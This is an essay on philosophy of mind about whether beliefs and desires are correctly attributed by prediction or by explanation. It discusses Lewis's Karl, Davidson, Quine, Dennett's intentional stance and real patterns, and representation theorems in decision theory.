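# Prediction and explanation as tests of what an agent believes and wants

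## What is it to attribute beliefs and desires to an agent correctly?

To attribute a belief to someone is to say how they take the world to be, and to attribute a desire is to say how they would like it to be. People make these attributions both to predict what others will do and to understand why they do it. Philosophers disagree about what makes an attribution correct. Some think it is enough that a set of beliefs and desires correctly predicts everything the agent does and would do. Others think the set must also explain the agent's behaviour, and that it could predict perfectly without doing so.

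Suppose a woman crosses the road to a café because she believes it sells coffee and she wants some. Someone who knew both the belief and the desire could have predicted that she would cross, or could explain afterwards why she did. Knowing only one of them would not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) makes the same point with the example of a person who expects rain. She will take an umbrella only if she also thinks it will keep the water off and doesn't want to get wet. The same belief goes with quite different behaviour when the desire is different.

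Because of this dependence, other pairs of belief and desire can explain the same action. Perhaps the woman has no interest in coffee, but believes that her brother is in the café and wants to see him. Perhaps she thinks it is about to rain and wants shelter. An observer who started from either pair would also have predicted that she would cross.

### Putting numbers on belief and desire

Believing and wanting are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a way things might be, such as that it will rain. The term goes back to Bertrand Russell. Hoping and fearing are also propositional attitudes, and one person may fear exactly what another hopes for. An interpretation of an agent is a complete assignment of beliefs and desires to that agent.

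Belief and desire both come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act would lead to that outcome.

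Suppose the woman's credence that the café is open is 0.8. Getting her coffee has utility 10, crossing and finding the door locked has utility −5, and staying where she is has utility 0. Crossing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, so she should cross.

Now she notices that the lights are off. Suppose she thinks an open café has its lights off 5% of the time and a closed one 90% of the time. Out of 100 cases like this one, the café would be open in 80, with its lights off in 4 of them, and closed in 20, with its lights off in 18 of them. It is open in only 4 of the 22 cases with the lights off, so her credence that it is open should fall to 4/22, or about 0.18. The standard rule for updating on evidence in this way is called conditionalisation. The expected utility of crossing is now about −2.3, so she should stay put.

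A very different set of numbers gives the same predictions. If her credence that the café is open starts at only 0.2 and the utility of coffee is 40, crossing has an expected utility of 4 before she notices the lights and about −4.4 afterwards, so she again crosses in the first case and stays in the second. These numbers describe a woman who doubts the café is open but is desperate for coffee, rather than one who is fairly confident it is open and would quite like a coffee. A bet on whether the café was open might distinguish the two, but it is harder to say whether some further piece of behaviour always can.

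### The problem of Karl

Radical interpretation is the project of working out what an agent believes, what they want and what their sentences mean from facts that do not presuppose any of these. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis posed this general problem by supposing that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what would have caused what. We know nothing at first about his mind or language, and have to work them out from the physical facts.

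Lewis thought the constraints on an answer came from common sense. Everyone has a rough theory of persons, made up of platitudes about how beliefs and desires normally relate to each other, to what people perceive and to what they do. Lewis drew six principles from this theory, most of them at least partly about Karl's language. The Rationalization Principle is the one that connects beliefs and desires to action. If Karl's arm goes up, a correct interpretation should give him beliefs and desires that make its going up good from his point of view. More exactly, what he did should have at least as high an expected utility, given those beliefs and desires, as anything else he might have done at that moment.

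"Behaviour" here means bare bodily movement. The data include the path Karl's fingers follow but not the fact that he is signing a cheque, because describing him as signing a cheque already credits him with an intention.

Lewis included decision theory among the platitudes, even though few people calculate when they choose, because he regarded it as a tidy statement of what everyone already assumes about choice. He did not think that anyone lives up to it. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* uses Lewis's later papers and letters to show that he assumed only that people are rational enough to make sense.

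In that later work, Lewis used "fit" for the match between an interpretation and behaviour. An interpretation fits when, whatever evidence the agent received, the agent would do what maximises expected utility after updating on it. Fit therefore depends on what the agent would do, not only on what the agent actually does. In Elliott's example, Karl is afraid of clowns but never runs from one, because the circus never comes to town. His fear consists partly in the fact that he would run if he saw one.

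Lewis was writing partly in response to Donald Davidson, who started with less evidence. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson asked how one could understand a speaker without already knowing in detail what the speaker believes and intends. The interpreter works from behaviour, particularly from which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances, as Gross explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*. What a person holds true depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, so the interpreter has to work out both together. But holding a sentence true is already a mental attitude, so in that respect Davidson's evidence is less austere than Lewis's.

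Davidson's teacher W. V. O. Quine had started from translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* retells his story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She guesses that it means "Lo, a rabbit", and checks the guess by trying the word on other occasions and watching for assent or dissent. But "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" passes every such check too, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

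### Finding out what someone believes, and what makes it true

Quine's conclusion is about what there is to know, not only what the linguist can tell. People often confuse the question of what there is to know with the question of how we come to know it, but Lewis kept them apart. He wrote that his question about Karl's beliefs was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out. Lewis used the investigator who knows all the physics to dramatise this problem.

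The distinction affects what we can conclude from a successful prediction. Suppose a detective guesses a suspect's motive and tests the guess by predicting the suspect's next move. If the prediction comes true, that is evidence for the motive, though like other evidence it can mislead. To say that having the motive consists in being predictable in that way is a much bolder claim. The two views also differ about underdetermination, where conflicting interpretations are compatible with all the available facts. Someone who treats prediction as evidence can say that one of the interpretations may still be true, though nobody will ever know which, while someone who thinks predictive success makes an interpretation true has to say that there is nothing further to know.

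Which attitudes an agent has is also a different question from whether it has any. The best interpretation of a stone, in a sense, is that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there. That interpretation is better than one on which the stone wants to be in Paris and knows the way, but this doesn't show that the stone wants anything. Lewis allowed that Karl might have no beliefs or desires, and he took it to be an empirical claim, though a very secure one, that nearly every human being has them. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland reject that claim and expect neuroscience to replace talk of belief much as chemistry replaced talk of phlogiston. Daniel Dennett's criterion for having beliefs, by contrast, is predictability by what he calls the intentional stance, the strategy of treating a thing as a rational agent.

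### Interpretationism and its main rival

Interpretationism is the view that an agent's beliefs and desires are those that the correct interpretation attributes to it. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, attributes a version of this view to both Dennett and Davidson. He explains it with an imaginary interpreter, an idealised human being who knows all the relevant non-mental facts and makes no mistakes in using them. For example, a woman believes that a café sells coffee if and only if this interpreter would attribute that belief to her.

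The claim is trivial if the interpreter already knows what the woman thinks or is infallible by stipulation. The interpreter's verdicts would then match the truth, but we would learn nothing about belief. The claim is also trivial if "correct" in the definition just means "matches what the agent really believes", so an interpretationist has to explain correctness in some other way.

The main rival is representationalism, which holds that to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content, stored in the head and ready for use in reasoning and action. In the best-known version, Jerry Fodor's, these representations are sentences in a mental language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states his proposal roughly as the claim that a person believes that p if and only if some mental representation plays the belief role in her thinking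 and means that p. Representationalism is probably the majority position, as Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects it, acknowledges in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022).

On this view an attribution can be useful for prediction without naming anything in the head. Dennett objected to Fodor with the example of a chess program's designer, who said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful because an opponent can count on chasing that queen around the board, yet nothing in the rival's code amounts to a stored statement that the queen should come out early. Fodor's line of reply distinguishes the representations a system works with from the rules by which it works on them. The rival program represents positions on the board, but it never consults a rule about bringing the queen out early, so Fodor's theory doesn't require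 it to represent one. That seems a fair defence of representationalism, but it concedes that people can predict a system well by crediting it with a belief that corresponds to no representation inside it. The two sides disagree over what to say about such beliefs.

The two views can be combined. Fodor's formula doesn't specify what gives an inner representation its meaning. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, gives an interpretationist answer: the correct way to assign contents to an agent's inner states is the one that makes the agent most rational. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, wonders whether this is still interpretationism, since earlier versions started from whole agents and their behaviour.

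Lewis is hard to place for a similar reason. His 1974 paper reads as though Karl's evidence and behaviour settled everything, but in a postscript in *Philosophical Papers* (1983), Lewis called that way of stating the problem "unduly individualistic" and compared Karl to a pocket calculator. In a mass-produced model, a hardware state counts as storing a particular number in register 17 because of what that state normally does in calculators of that model. Lewis thought that a defective unit in that state still has the number in the register, even though the state does something else in that unit. Likewise, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that is the desire for fame in human beings generally, even if the best interpretation of Karl on his own would leave that desire out. If Lewis was right, the interpretation that best predicts a person's behaviour can be wrong about what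 that person believes or wants.

### Two criteria of correctness

According to the predictive criterion, an interpretation is correct if it predicts the agent's behaviour at least as well as any rival. Byrne quotes a formula of Dennett's that comes close to this, that to really believe something is for that belief to occur in the "best (most predictive) interpretation" of the agent. According to the explanatory criterion, a correct interpretation must also show why the agent acted as she did.

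A point of Davidson's suggests that attitudes an agent really has can predict her action without explaining it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, people often have several reasons for doing what they do, but only one of them is the reason they did it. Suppose the woman wants coffee and would also be glad to see her brother, who she knows is in the café. An observer could predict from either pair of attitudes that she would cross. But if she crossed for the coffee, the explanation that mentions her brother is false, even though she has every attitude it mentions. Davidson concluded that explaining an action by a reason means giving its cause.

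A defender of the predictive criterion can reply that we should test more predictions. Would she have crossed if her brother had been elsewhere, or if the coffee machine had been broken? If the answers differ, they show which reason she acted on, and an interpretation that ignores the difference will eventually lead to a false prediction. This reply depends on whether every difference in why someone acted would show up in what they do or would do.

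The condition "at least as well as any rival" allows several conflicting interpretations to pass at once. According to Chalmers, such interpretations are easy to construct by taking a successful one and shuffling the contents of its beliefs and desires in matching ways, so that the agent's actions still suit her ends. Dennett and Davidson accept that in some cases there is no fact about which of several equally good interpretations is right. Lewis accepted this only where no interpretation satisfies every constraint and different compromises are possible. He wrote that if anyone proved that two different assignments of belief and desire could both satisfy all the known constraints perfectly, that would only prove that we had not yet found all the constraints. Many who worry about such ties add a principle of charity, which favours interpretations on which the agent is right or reasonable.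 Where the rival interpretations already predict equally well, this principle needs a justification other than better prediction.

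## Does reliable prediction make something a believer?

Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that it does. He thought that being a believer is just being something whose behavior an observer can predict, reliably and in quantity, by treating it as a rational agent. On this view, for it to have a particular belief is just for the most predictive interpretation of its behavior to include that belief.

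### Predicting a chess computer

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. You could start from its physical state and use the laws of physics to trace the effects of your own move through the circuits. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, called this the physical stance, and thought it would work in principle but was hopeless in practice. You could instead take the design stance, ignoring the circuits and working through the program's instructions on the assumption that the machine carries them out properly. But by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. You could still take the intentional stance, which means asking what move would be best for a player who had the computer's information and wanted to win, and expecting the computer to make that move.

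The intentional stance takes much less work than the design stance, but its predictions can fail in more ways. Both kinds of prediction fail if the computer breaks down, but an intentional-stance prediction also fails if the computer works as intended but plays a poor move because it was designed badly. Intentional-stance predictions are often unspecific too. In a typical position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, and you may not be able to predict from the intentional stance which of these the computer will play.

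To use the intentional stance on a person, you have to decide what she believes and wants. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute the beliefs and desires she ought to have, given her situation. For beliefs, this means assuming she knows the truths that are relevant to her and that her experience has made available. If she watched someone load a gun, you need a very good story before you accept that she didn't know it was loaded. For desires, you start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then add whatever she thinks will help her get them. False beliefs need a special history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who mistakenly believes there is a snake on the next barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett guessed that the rule about relevant truths would account for more than 90% of anyone's beliefs.

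This amounts to a principle of charity, which Dennett defends by arguing that we could not predict anything without it. If we think a mouse believes there is a cat to its left and wants to avoid cats, we can predict where it will go only if we also assume that it can reason from that belief and desire. So we start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our estimate as we find mistakes. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that this leaves too little room for people who reason badly.

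In 1971 Dennett left open whether the chess computer really has beliefs. He wrote that we could call its states beliefs or "belief-analogues" and would make the same predictions either way. He also thought that the intentional stance did not explain the most important thing, the computer's ability to play well. We assume that ability when we predict that it will make good moves, and we have to look at its design to explain it. By 1981 he accepted that such systems really have beliefs, so he needed to say why his account did not make everything a believer.

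### Lecterns and thermostats

Dennett's own example of the difficulty was the lectern he was speaking from. It behaves just as we would expect if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. Dennett does not count it as a believer, because this interpretation gives us no predictive power we lacked before. We already knew that the lectern would not move, and we chose its belief and desire to fit. So the intentional stance has to provide accurate predictions that we could not easily have got in some other way.

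Dennett is more willing to credit thermostats with beliefs. We can predict when a thermostat will turn off the boiler by attributing to it a few beliefs about the temperature and a desire for the room to be warm. But if we connected the same device to a different sensor and switch, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing in the device makes its states about heat. Dennett suggests a more modest description, with letters as placeholders, on which the device can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K.

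Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to work out that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs that a device organised this way could do, and so the number of things its states could be about. Eventually, Dennett thinks, only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. A system therefore needs complex internal organisation to pass the predictive test, even though the test mentions only behaviour.

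He compares this to codebreaking, where a longer coded text is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. Formal proofs of underdetermination test how far the comparison holds. Richer links to the world seem to help more in settling what a belief is about than in settling how strong it is. For example, the woman who doubts that the café is open but is desperate for coffee may have the same links to the café as one who is fairly confident that it is open and would quite like a cup.

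Jonathan Bennett, who describes himself as being in Dennett's camp, thinks the thermostat should never have counted as a believer. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett 1993) proposes a "unity condition": we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when this brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature might wave its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The chemical explains everything it does, so we needn't mention what it wants. Another animal might run, swim or climb to get food, depending on what it sees, hears or smells. The only thing these occasions have in common is that the animal could do something to get food. A thermostat is like the creature with the tentacles. Bennett's condition also gives a better reason for excluding the lectern, one that doesn't depend on what observers already know.

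The same approach helps to settle what an animal believes. Suppose an animal usually snaps at flies but sometimes at bits of bark that blow past. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes wrong, or that it always thinks, correctly, that it is getting something small and dark. Both descriptions predict the snapping. If the animal also catches flies in other ways and ignores bark everywhere else, Bennett takes that as evidence that it was trying to catch flies all along.

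Bennett holds that talk of beliefs and desires is explanatory by nature, and that whatever explains must also predict. Suppose we have seen an animal run, swim and climb for food, and now it can get food only by digging. We have reason to expect it to dig only if its earlier successes were not a coincidence. Bennett gives two possible reasons to think they were not: natural selection preserved the mechanisms behind them because they got food, or the animal learns from experience what gets it food. If he is right, a prediction about a new kind of case relies on the old cases having some explanation.

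### The Martians and the stockbroker

Dennett says the lectern is not a believer because we can predict it without the intentional stance. By the same reasoning, we may not be believers either from the point of view of someone who could predict us without it. Robert Nozick put this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict Wall Street's closing prices days in advance by following every particle there, without ever supposing that anyone believes or wants anything.

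Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the order with countless other movements and sounds, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. If the Martians don't see that, they have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it.

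Yet the Martians predict perfectly. If they still miss something, it looks as though prediction is not the test after all.

One answer is that Dennett's formula is for ranking interpretations. A physical description of the broker includes no beliefs or desires, so it isn't an interpretation in this sense and can't be the most predictive one. Whether he is a believer depends on how well the intentional stance would predict his behavior, which is an objective matter even if the Martians never adopt that stance. So the story doesn't show that an interpretation could predict perfectly and still be wrong.

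Dennett seems to concede that accurate prediction is not everything. His Martian physicists could predict what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his other hand, or under any other variation we cared to name. But they could not say what all the variations have in common, which is that each is an order for 500 shares. Dennett compares them to someone who doesn't realise that various different devices would serve as a spark plug, and who therefore hasn't understood what an internal combustion engine is. A large part of what people usually want from an explanation is to understand which differences would matter and which would not.

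His next story suggests how he could still describe what is missing in predictive terms. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. From this, a human observer predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of physical events, including how the car will slow at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. To the Martian, the human's success would look like magic. On this account, what matters is how much an observer can predict from how little information.

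McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, point out that predicting the path of a rolling rock could seem just as miraculous. Someone glances at a rugged slope, sees nothing that could stop the rock, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who had to compute every bounce would be equally amazed, though the rock has no beliefs. Dennett could answer that only the dinner prediction depends on treating someone as rational. McGregor and Chrisley would call that circular, since he defines the intentional stance in terms of belief and then defines belief in terms of the stance. The circularity seems fairly harmless, because a Martian with no idea what a belief is could still check whether the car arrived as predicted.

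### Patterns with noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a more exact account of what it means to predict a lot from a little information. His example is a frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black and so on, which makes five black bars. He then asks whether the bars are still there if random noise changes the colour of some of the dots.

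One way to send someone the picture is to give the colour of every dot in turn. This list, which Dennett calls the bit map, takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Another way is to state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. It takes about 10 bits to identify one dot out of 900, so if nine dots are wrong, listing them takes about 90 bits and the whole message is far shorter than the bit map. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing them one at a time would take more than 900 bits, but the most efficient code for the exceptions needs only about 730. If half the dots are wrong, stating the rule saves nothing.

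On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore be real even if it is imperfect or nobody has noticed it, and he thinks that belief and desire are real but imperfect patterns. To predict that a woman will duck when you throw a brick at her, you need to know little more than that she sees it coming and doesn't want it to hit her. You could not in practice make the same prediction by tracing the light from the brick to her eyes and the signals from there to her muscles. She may fail to duck because she is tired or confused, and someone using the intentional stance treats such failures as noise.

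Another of Dennett's examples puts us in the Martians' position. John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of squares, each of which is on or off. At every tick, a square with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it was, and any other square goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's future without error. But in principle, on the order of ten trillion squares could be arranged to work as a computer that plays chess. Someone who recognised the arrangement could predict what it would do next by looking for a good move, at some risk of being wrong, instead of calculating trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Dennett counts the pattern this person has found as real, even though the rule for the squares is enough to predict everything.

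Dennett called his view mild realism and compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point rather than a part of the object, but it is worth taking seriously because it helps describe real forces. He contrasted it with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as exactly defined but useless. Richard Rorty thought the pattern of belief existed only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett replied that astrologers see elaborate patterns too, but nobody has got rich by betting on them, only by selling them to others. In a later podcast interview, Preposterous Universe's *Daniel Dennett on Minds, Patterns, and the Scientific Image*, he used the question "can you make money betting on it?" to test whether a pattern is real.

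Fodor's realism was much stronger, since he expected to find the pattern again, with less noise, among structures in the brain. Dennett thought this might be true but did not have to be. You can produce speckled bars by printing perfect ones and adding noise, but you can also scatter dots most thickly around five positions and then repeatedly recolour small patches of the frame to match their majority colour, without ever having perfect bars underneath. Dennett's view therefore leaves open how strange the process behind a believer's behaviour could be, and a machine that looked up all its replies in a vast table is a hard case for him.

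Dennett thinks that beliefs can explain what people do even if they are only a pattern in what people do, because anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has already found a cause. A sign reading "Free Lunch" might draw a crowd to a restaurant in New York but not in Tokyo, because it more reliably makes New Yorkers believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the letters would affect the crowd much less than changing what passers-by take them to mean. If the size of the crowd varies with the belief, then by the ordinary standards of experiment the belief makes a difference. This is probably Dennett's best reason for thinking that a sufficiently predictive interpretation also explains behaviour. The argument covers only interpretations that stay accurate when circumstances vary, which requires a good deal more than predicting what actually happens.

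Dennett also argues that we can interpret other people only because we can predict them. R. A. Sharpe had objected that Proust shows us many possible lives, and that prediction is not what matters most in any of them. Dennett agreed, but replied that unpredictable people are interesting only against a background of routine predictability. He may well be right that we could not understand people without being able to predict them, but it doesn't follow that understanding them is the same thing as predicting them.

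Other philosophers have doubted that compression and prediction can tell us which patterns are real. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, notes that we can describe any set of data as the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder. How far a pattern compresses the data depends on that remainder. So by changing the other influences in an experiment, we could make a spurious pattern compress the results better than a genuine one, even though the cause of the genuine pattern still acted as before. McAllister thinks prediction is no better as a criterion, because whether a pattern carries over to new data depends on how much noise we accept. He concludes that if any pattern is real, then all of them are. In that case, calling beliefs real patterns doesn't set them apart from any other pattern. But some interpretations still win bets and others don't, and Dennett's account of belief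 can rely on that difference.

Tyler Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (2022) defines real patterns more strictly, by how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is real, a short computer program should be able to do the interpreting. This would count against interpretations that work only because someone contrived them to. Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* makes explanation part of the definition by counting patterns as real if we need them in generalisations that "predict and explain" how the world behaves.

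### When two interpretations do equally well

Dennett accepted that two conflicting interpretations of a person might both describe real patterns. In *Real Patterns*, he imagines that Brown and Jones have each interpreted a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but sometimes make different predictions. Brown might predict that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones that she won't. Sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and in the long run they do equally well. Each attributes the failures to noise, and neither can find anything in the results that would improve their interpretation. Dennett says that no deeper fact makes one of these interpretations the true account of Ella's beliefs.

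Dennett holds to this even if Ella does kill herself. Jones can treat that as one more failed prediction, as Brown did the times Ella ordered the steak instead of the lobster. But Dennett thinks an interpretation is wrong if it keeps needing new fantasies to save it. For example, someone might insist that Ella thought the gun wasn't loaded because she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, and then need another fantasy to explain that mistake.

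Brown and Jones have equally good records, but they don't make the same predictions. Dennett also considers two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which outputs are errors. He says the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without conflicting. Dennett thought this comparison missed the more serious possibility that rival interpretations could lead to conflicting predictions, as when Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will live. But he had said in 1981 that radically different interpretations with equal support were a negligible problem in practice for anything as complex as a human being.

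One might object that if we had examined Ella closely in the last second before her death, the evidence would have favoured Brown. Dennett agrees, but says that looking so closely means abandoning the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. This is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks that beliefs and desires should explain what people do. Brown's interpretation gives Ella a reason for killing herself, while Jones's treats her death as noise, which doesn't explain it. But Jones can explain other things Ella did that Brown can't. To prefer Brown's interpretation, we would have to say that some actions need explaining more than others, and we can't work out which ones from the number of bets Brown and Jones have each won.

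## How many different interpretations predict the same behaviour?

Brown and Jones make different predictions about Ella, even if neither does better in the long run. Other conflicting interpretations make the same predictions, so no possible behaviour could be evidence for one over another. On the usual theory of rational choice, every agent has infinitely many such interpretations if there is something in the world it can neither observe nor affect.

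### Lewis's condition of fit

Elliott states Lewis's condition with two functions. P gives the agent's credence in each possible world before it has any evidence, where a possible world is a complete way that everything might be. U gives the utility of each world. If the agent receives evidence e, its credence in a world w changes from P(w) to P(w | e), its credence in w conditional on e. The value of an act b is then the average utility of the worlds in which the agent receives e and does b, weighted by credence:

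V(b | e) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w | b and e) × U(w)

P and U fit the agent if, for every e it might receive, it would then do something whose value is at least as high as any alternative's. The same P and U must cover everything the agent would do, so an interpreter can't make them fit by inventing new beliefs for each occasion. But if two pairs of functions always rank the agent's options in the same order, either both pairs fit or neither does.

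### From choices to credences

In the café example, the confident woman had a credence of 0.8 that the café was open, and utilities of 10 for coffee and −5 for a locked door, so crossing was worth 7. The doubtful woman had a credence of 0.2 and a utility of 40 for coffee. If a locked door has a utility of only −1.25 for her, crossing is also worth 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × (−1.25) = 7. The two interpretations predict the same behaviour because the product of credence and utility for each outcome is the same for both women, 8 for the coffee and −1 for the locked door. Evidence about the café changes the ratio between these products equally for both women, so both still stay put if the lights are off.

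A bet might tell the two women apart. If we offer each woman £10 for betting correctly on whether the café is open, the confident woman should bet that it is open and the doubtful woman that it is closed. We could then measure each woman's credence by offering further choices. If a woman is indifferent between betting £10 on the café being open and drawing from 100 tickets, 80 of which win £10, her credence that it is open is 0.8.

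Representation theorems generalise this method. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describe the typical result. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, there is exactly one assignment of credences and one of utilities (apart from the choice of zero and unit for the utility scale) on which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. One constraint is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa must prefer tea to cocoa. Others are more technical and usually require the agent to have preferences over an enormous range of options.

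An interpretationist would welcome such a theorem, because if choices reveal preferences, and preferences determine credences and utilities, only one interpretation could predict everything an agent would choose.

But the bet reveals the woman's credence only if £10 is worth the same to her whether or not the café is open. Suppose that the doubtful woman values everything four times as much as the confident woman does if the café is open, and a quarter as much if it is closed. She will then bet that it is open, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2. Elliott explains in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* that we can replace an agent's credences with almost any others, as long as they don't rule out anything the old ones allowed, and adjust the utilities to compensate. The value of money is unlikely to depend on whether a café is open, but it might well depend on whether one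 is alive to spend it. The standard theorems get a unique answer partly by excluding utilities that vary in this way.

### Which differences are real?

The philosopher Lyle Zynda found another way to represent the same preferences. His method multiplies each of the confident woman's credences by 9 and adds 1, so that 0.8 becomes 8.2 and 0.2 becomes 2.8. The new numbers break the rules of probability, since they add up to 11 while certainty becomes 10. The method also changes the rule for evaluating acts, multiplying each outcome's utility by its new number and then subtracting the utility once. Crossing now has a value of (82 − 10) + (−14 + 5) = 63, which is nine times its old value. Every other act's value is also multiplied by nine, so her preferences stay the same.

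We could conclude that her preferences don't settle whether her credences obey the rules of probability, but Elliott thinks Zynda has only changed the notation. We could record 2 metres as 100 and 3 metres as 1,000, and multiply the numbers when we lay two rods end to end. The product, 100,000, would stand for 5 metres. Nobody would think we had discovered a different kind of length, and Zynda's numbers similarly keep all the structure of the original credences.

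Some alternative interpretations seem to differ only in notation, but not all do. Suppose the woman's credence that the café is open is really 0.7, but she is an optimist who gives a 70% chance of the better outcome as much weight as an ordinary person gives an 80% chance. The worse outcome is worth −5 to her and the better one 10, so the value of crossing is −5 + 0.8 × 15 = 7. If her optimism offsets her lower credences in the same way everywhere, she will make all the same choices as the confident woman, whose credence is 0.8 and who weighs chances in the ordinary way. Yet she is less sure that the café is open and more willing to take a chance. On the most natural reading, Elliott counts this as a different psychology, and he says the same when differences in utility make up for differences in credence.

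Meacham and Weisberg make the more basic objection that being representable as having certain credences is not the same as having them. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank clerk, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, but he still prefers the action that will keep her safe. Anyone who applied the theorem to his preferences would assign him his old credences and utilities, which he no longer has.

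An interpretationist will reply that it makes no sense to say Holmes wants to harm Adler if he would protect her in every possible situation. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and point out that it relies on an extra assumption about how attitudes are connected to preferences, which is not part of the theorem. So the example doesn't refute interpretationism, but it does show that we can't establish interpretationism by proving a representation theorem. Meacham and Weisberg also doubt that preferences are all that matters to what someone believes, since beliefs are also tied to emotions, perception and memory. For example, many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

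### The bubble puzzle

The compensating utilities in the café example varied with something the woman could check. Lewis saw that an interpreter has even more freedom over things an agent can't check. He sketched an argument that anyone could be interpreted in wildly different ways if an interpretation only had to fit their behaviour, and Williams (2016) worked it out in full in *Representational Scepticism*.

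Karl sees a pile of banknotes in a box beyond his reach, on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, which will make the notes fly up so that he can catch them. The obvious interpretation is that he believes he lives in a normal world and wants to be rich in it. But for any normal world, there is another that matches it exactly within Karl's "bubble", Williams's term for the region Karl observes and acts on in his life, and has nothing outside it. Perhaps Karl believes he lives in such a void world, and wants to be rich only if he lives in one.

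Whether or not Karl hits the seesaw, he is in either a normal world or a void world that matches it. The credences in these worlds given below are conditional on what he does.

| World | Sensible credence | Sensible utility | Swapped credence | Swapped utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, normal | 0.98 | 100 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hits, void | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 100 |
| Doesn't hit, normal | 0.98 | 10 | 0.02 | 0 |
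| Doesn't hit, void | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 10 |

On the sensible interpretation, hitting has a value of 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 0 = 98, and not hitting has a value of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8. On the swapped interpretation, the values are 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 100 = 98 and 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so Karl should hit the seesaw on either interpretation.

To prove that this always works, divide the possible worlds into cells, so that two worlds belong to the same cell if Karl receives the same evidence and does the same things in both. (Williams assumes for simplicity that there are finitely many worlds.) A cell's total credence is the sum of its worlds' credences, and its average utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by credence. Now take two interpretations that give every cell the same total credence and average utility, however much they differ about the worlds inside it.

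1. Any piece of evidence Karl might receive is true throughout some cells and false throughout the rest, and so is any statement about what he does. Its credence is the sum of the credences of the cells where it is true. Both interpretations therefore give it the same credence.
2. The value of an act is the average of the utilities of the cells in which Karl performs it, each weighted by its share of their total credence. The interpretations agree on all these numbers, so they give the act the same value.
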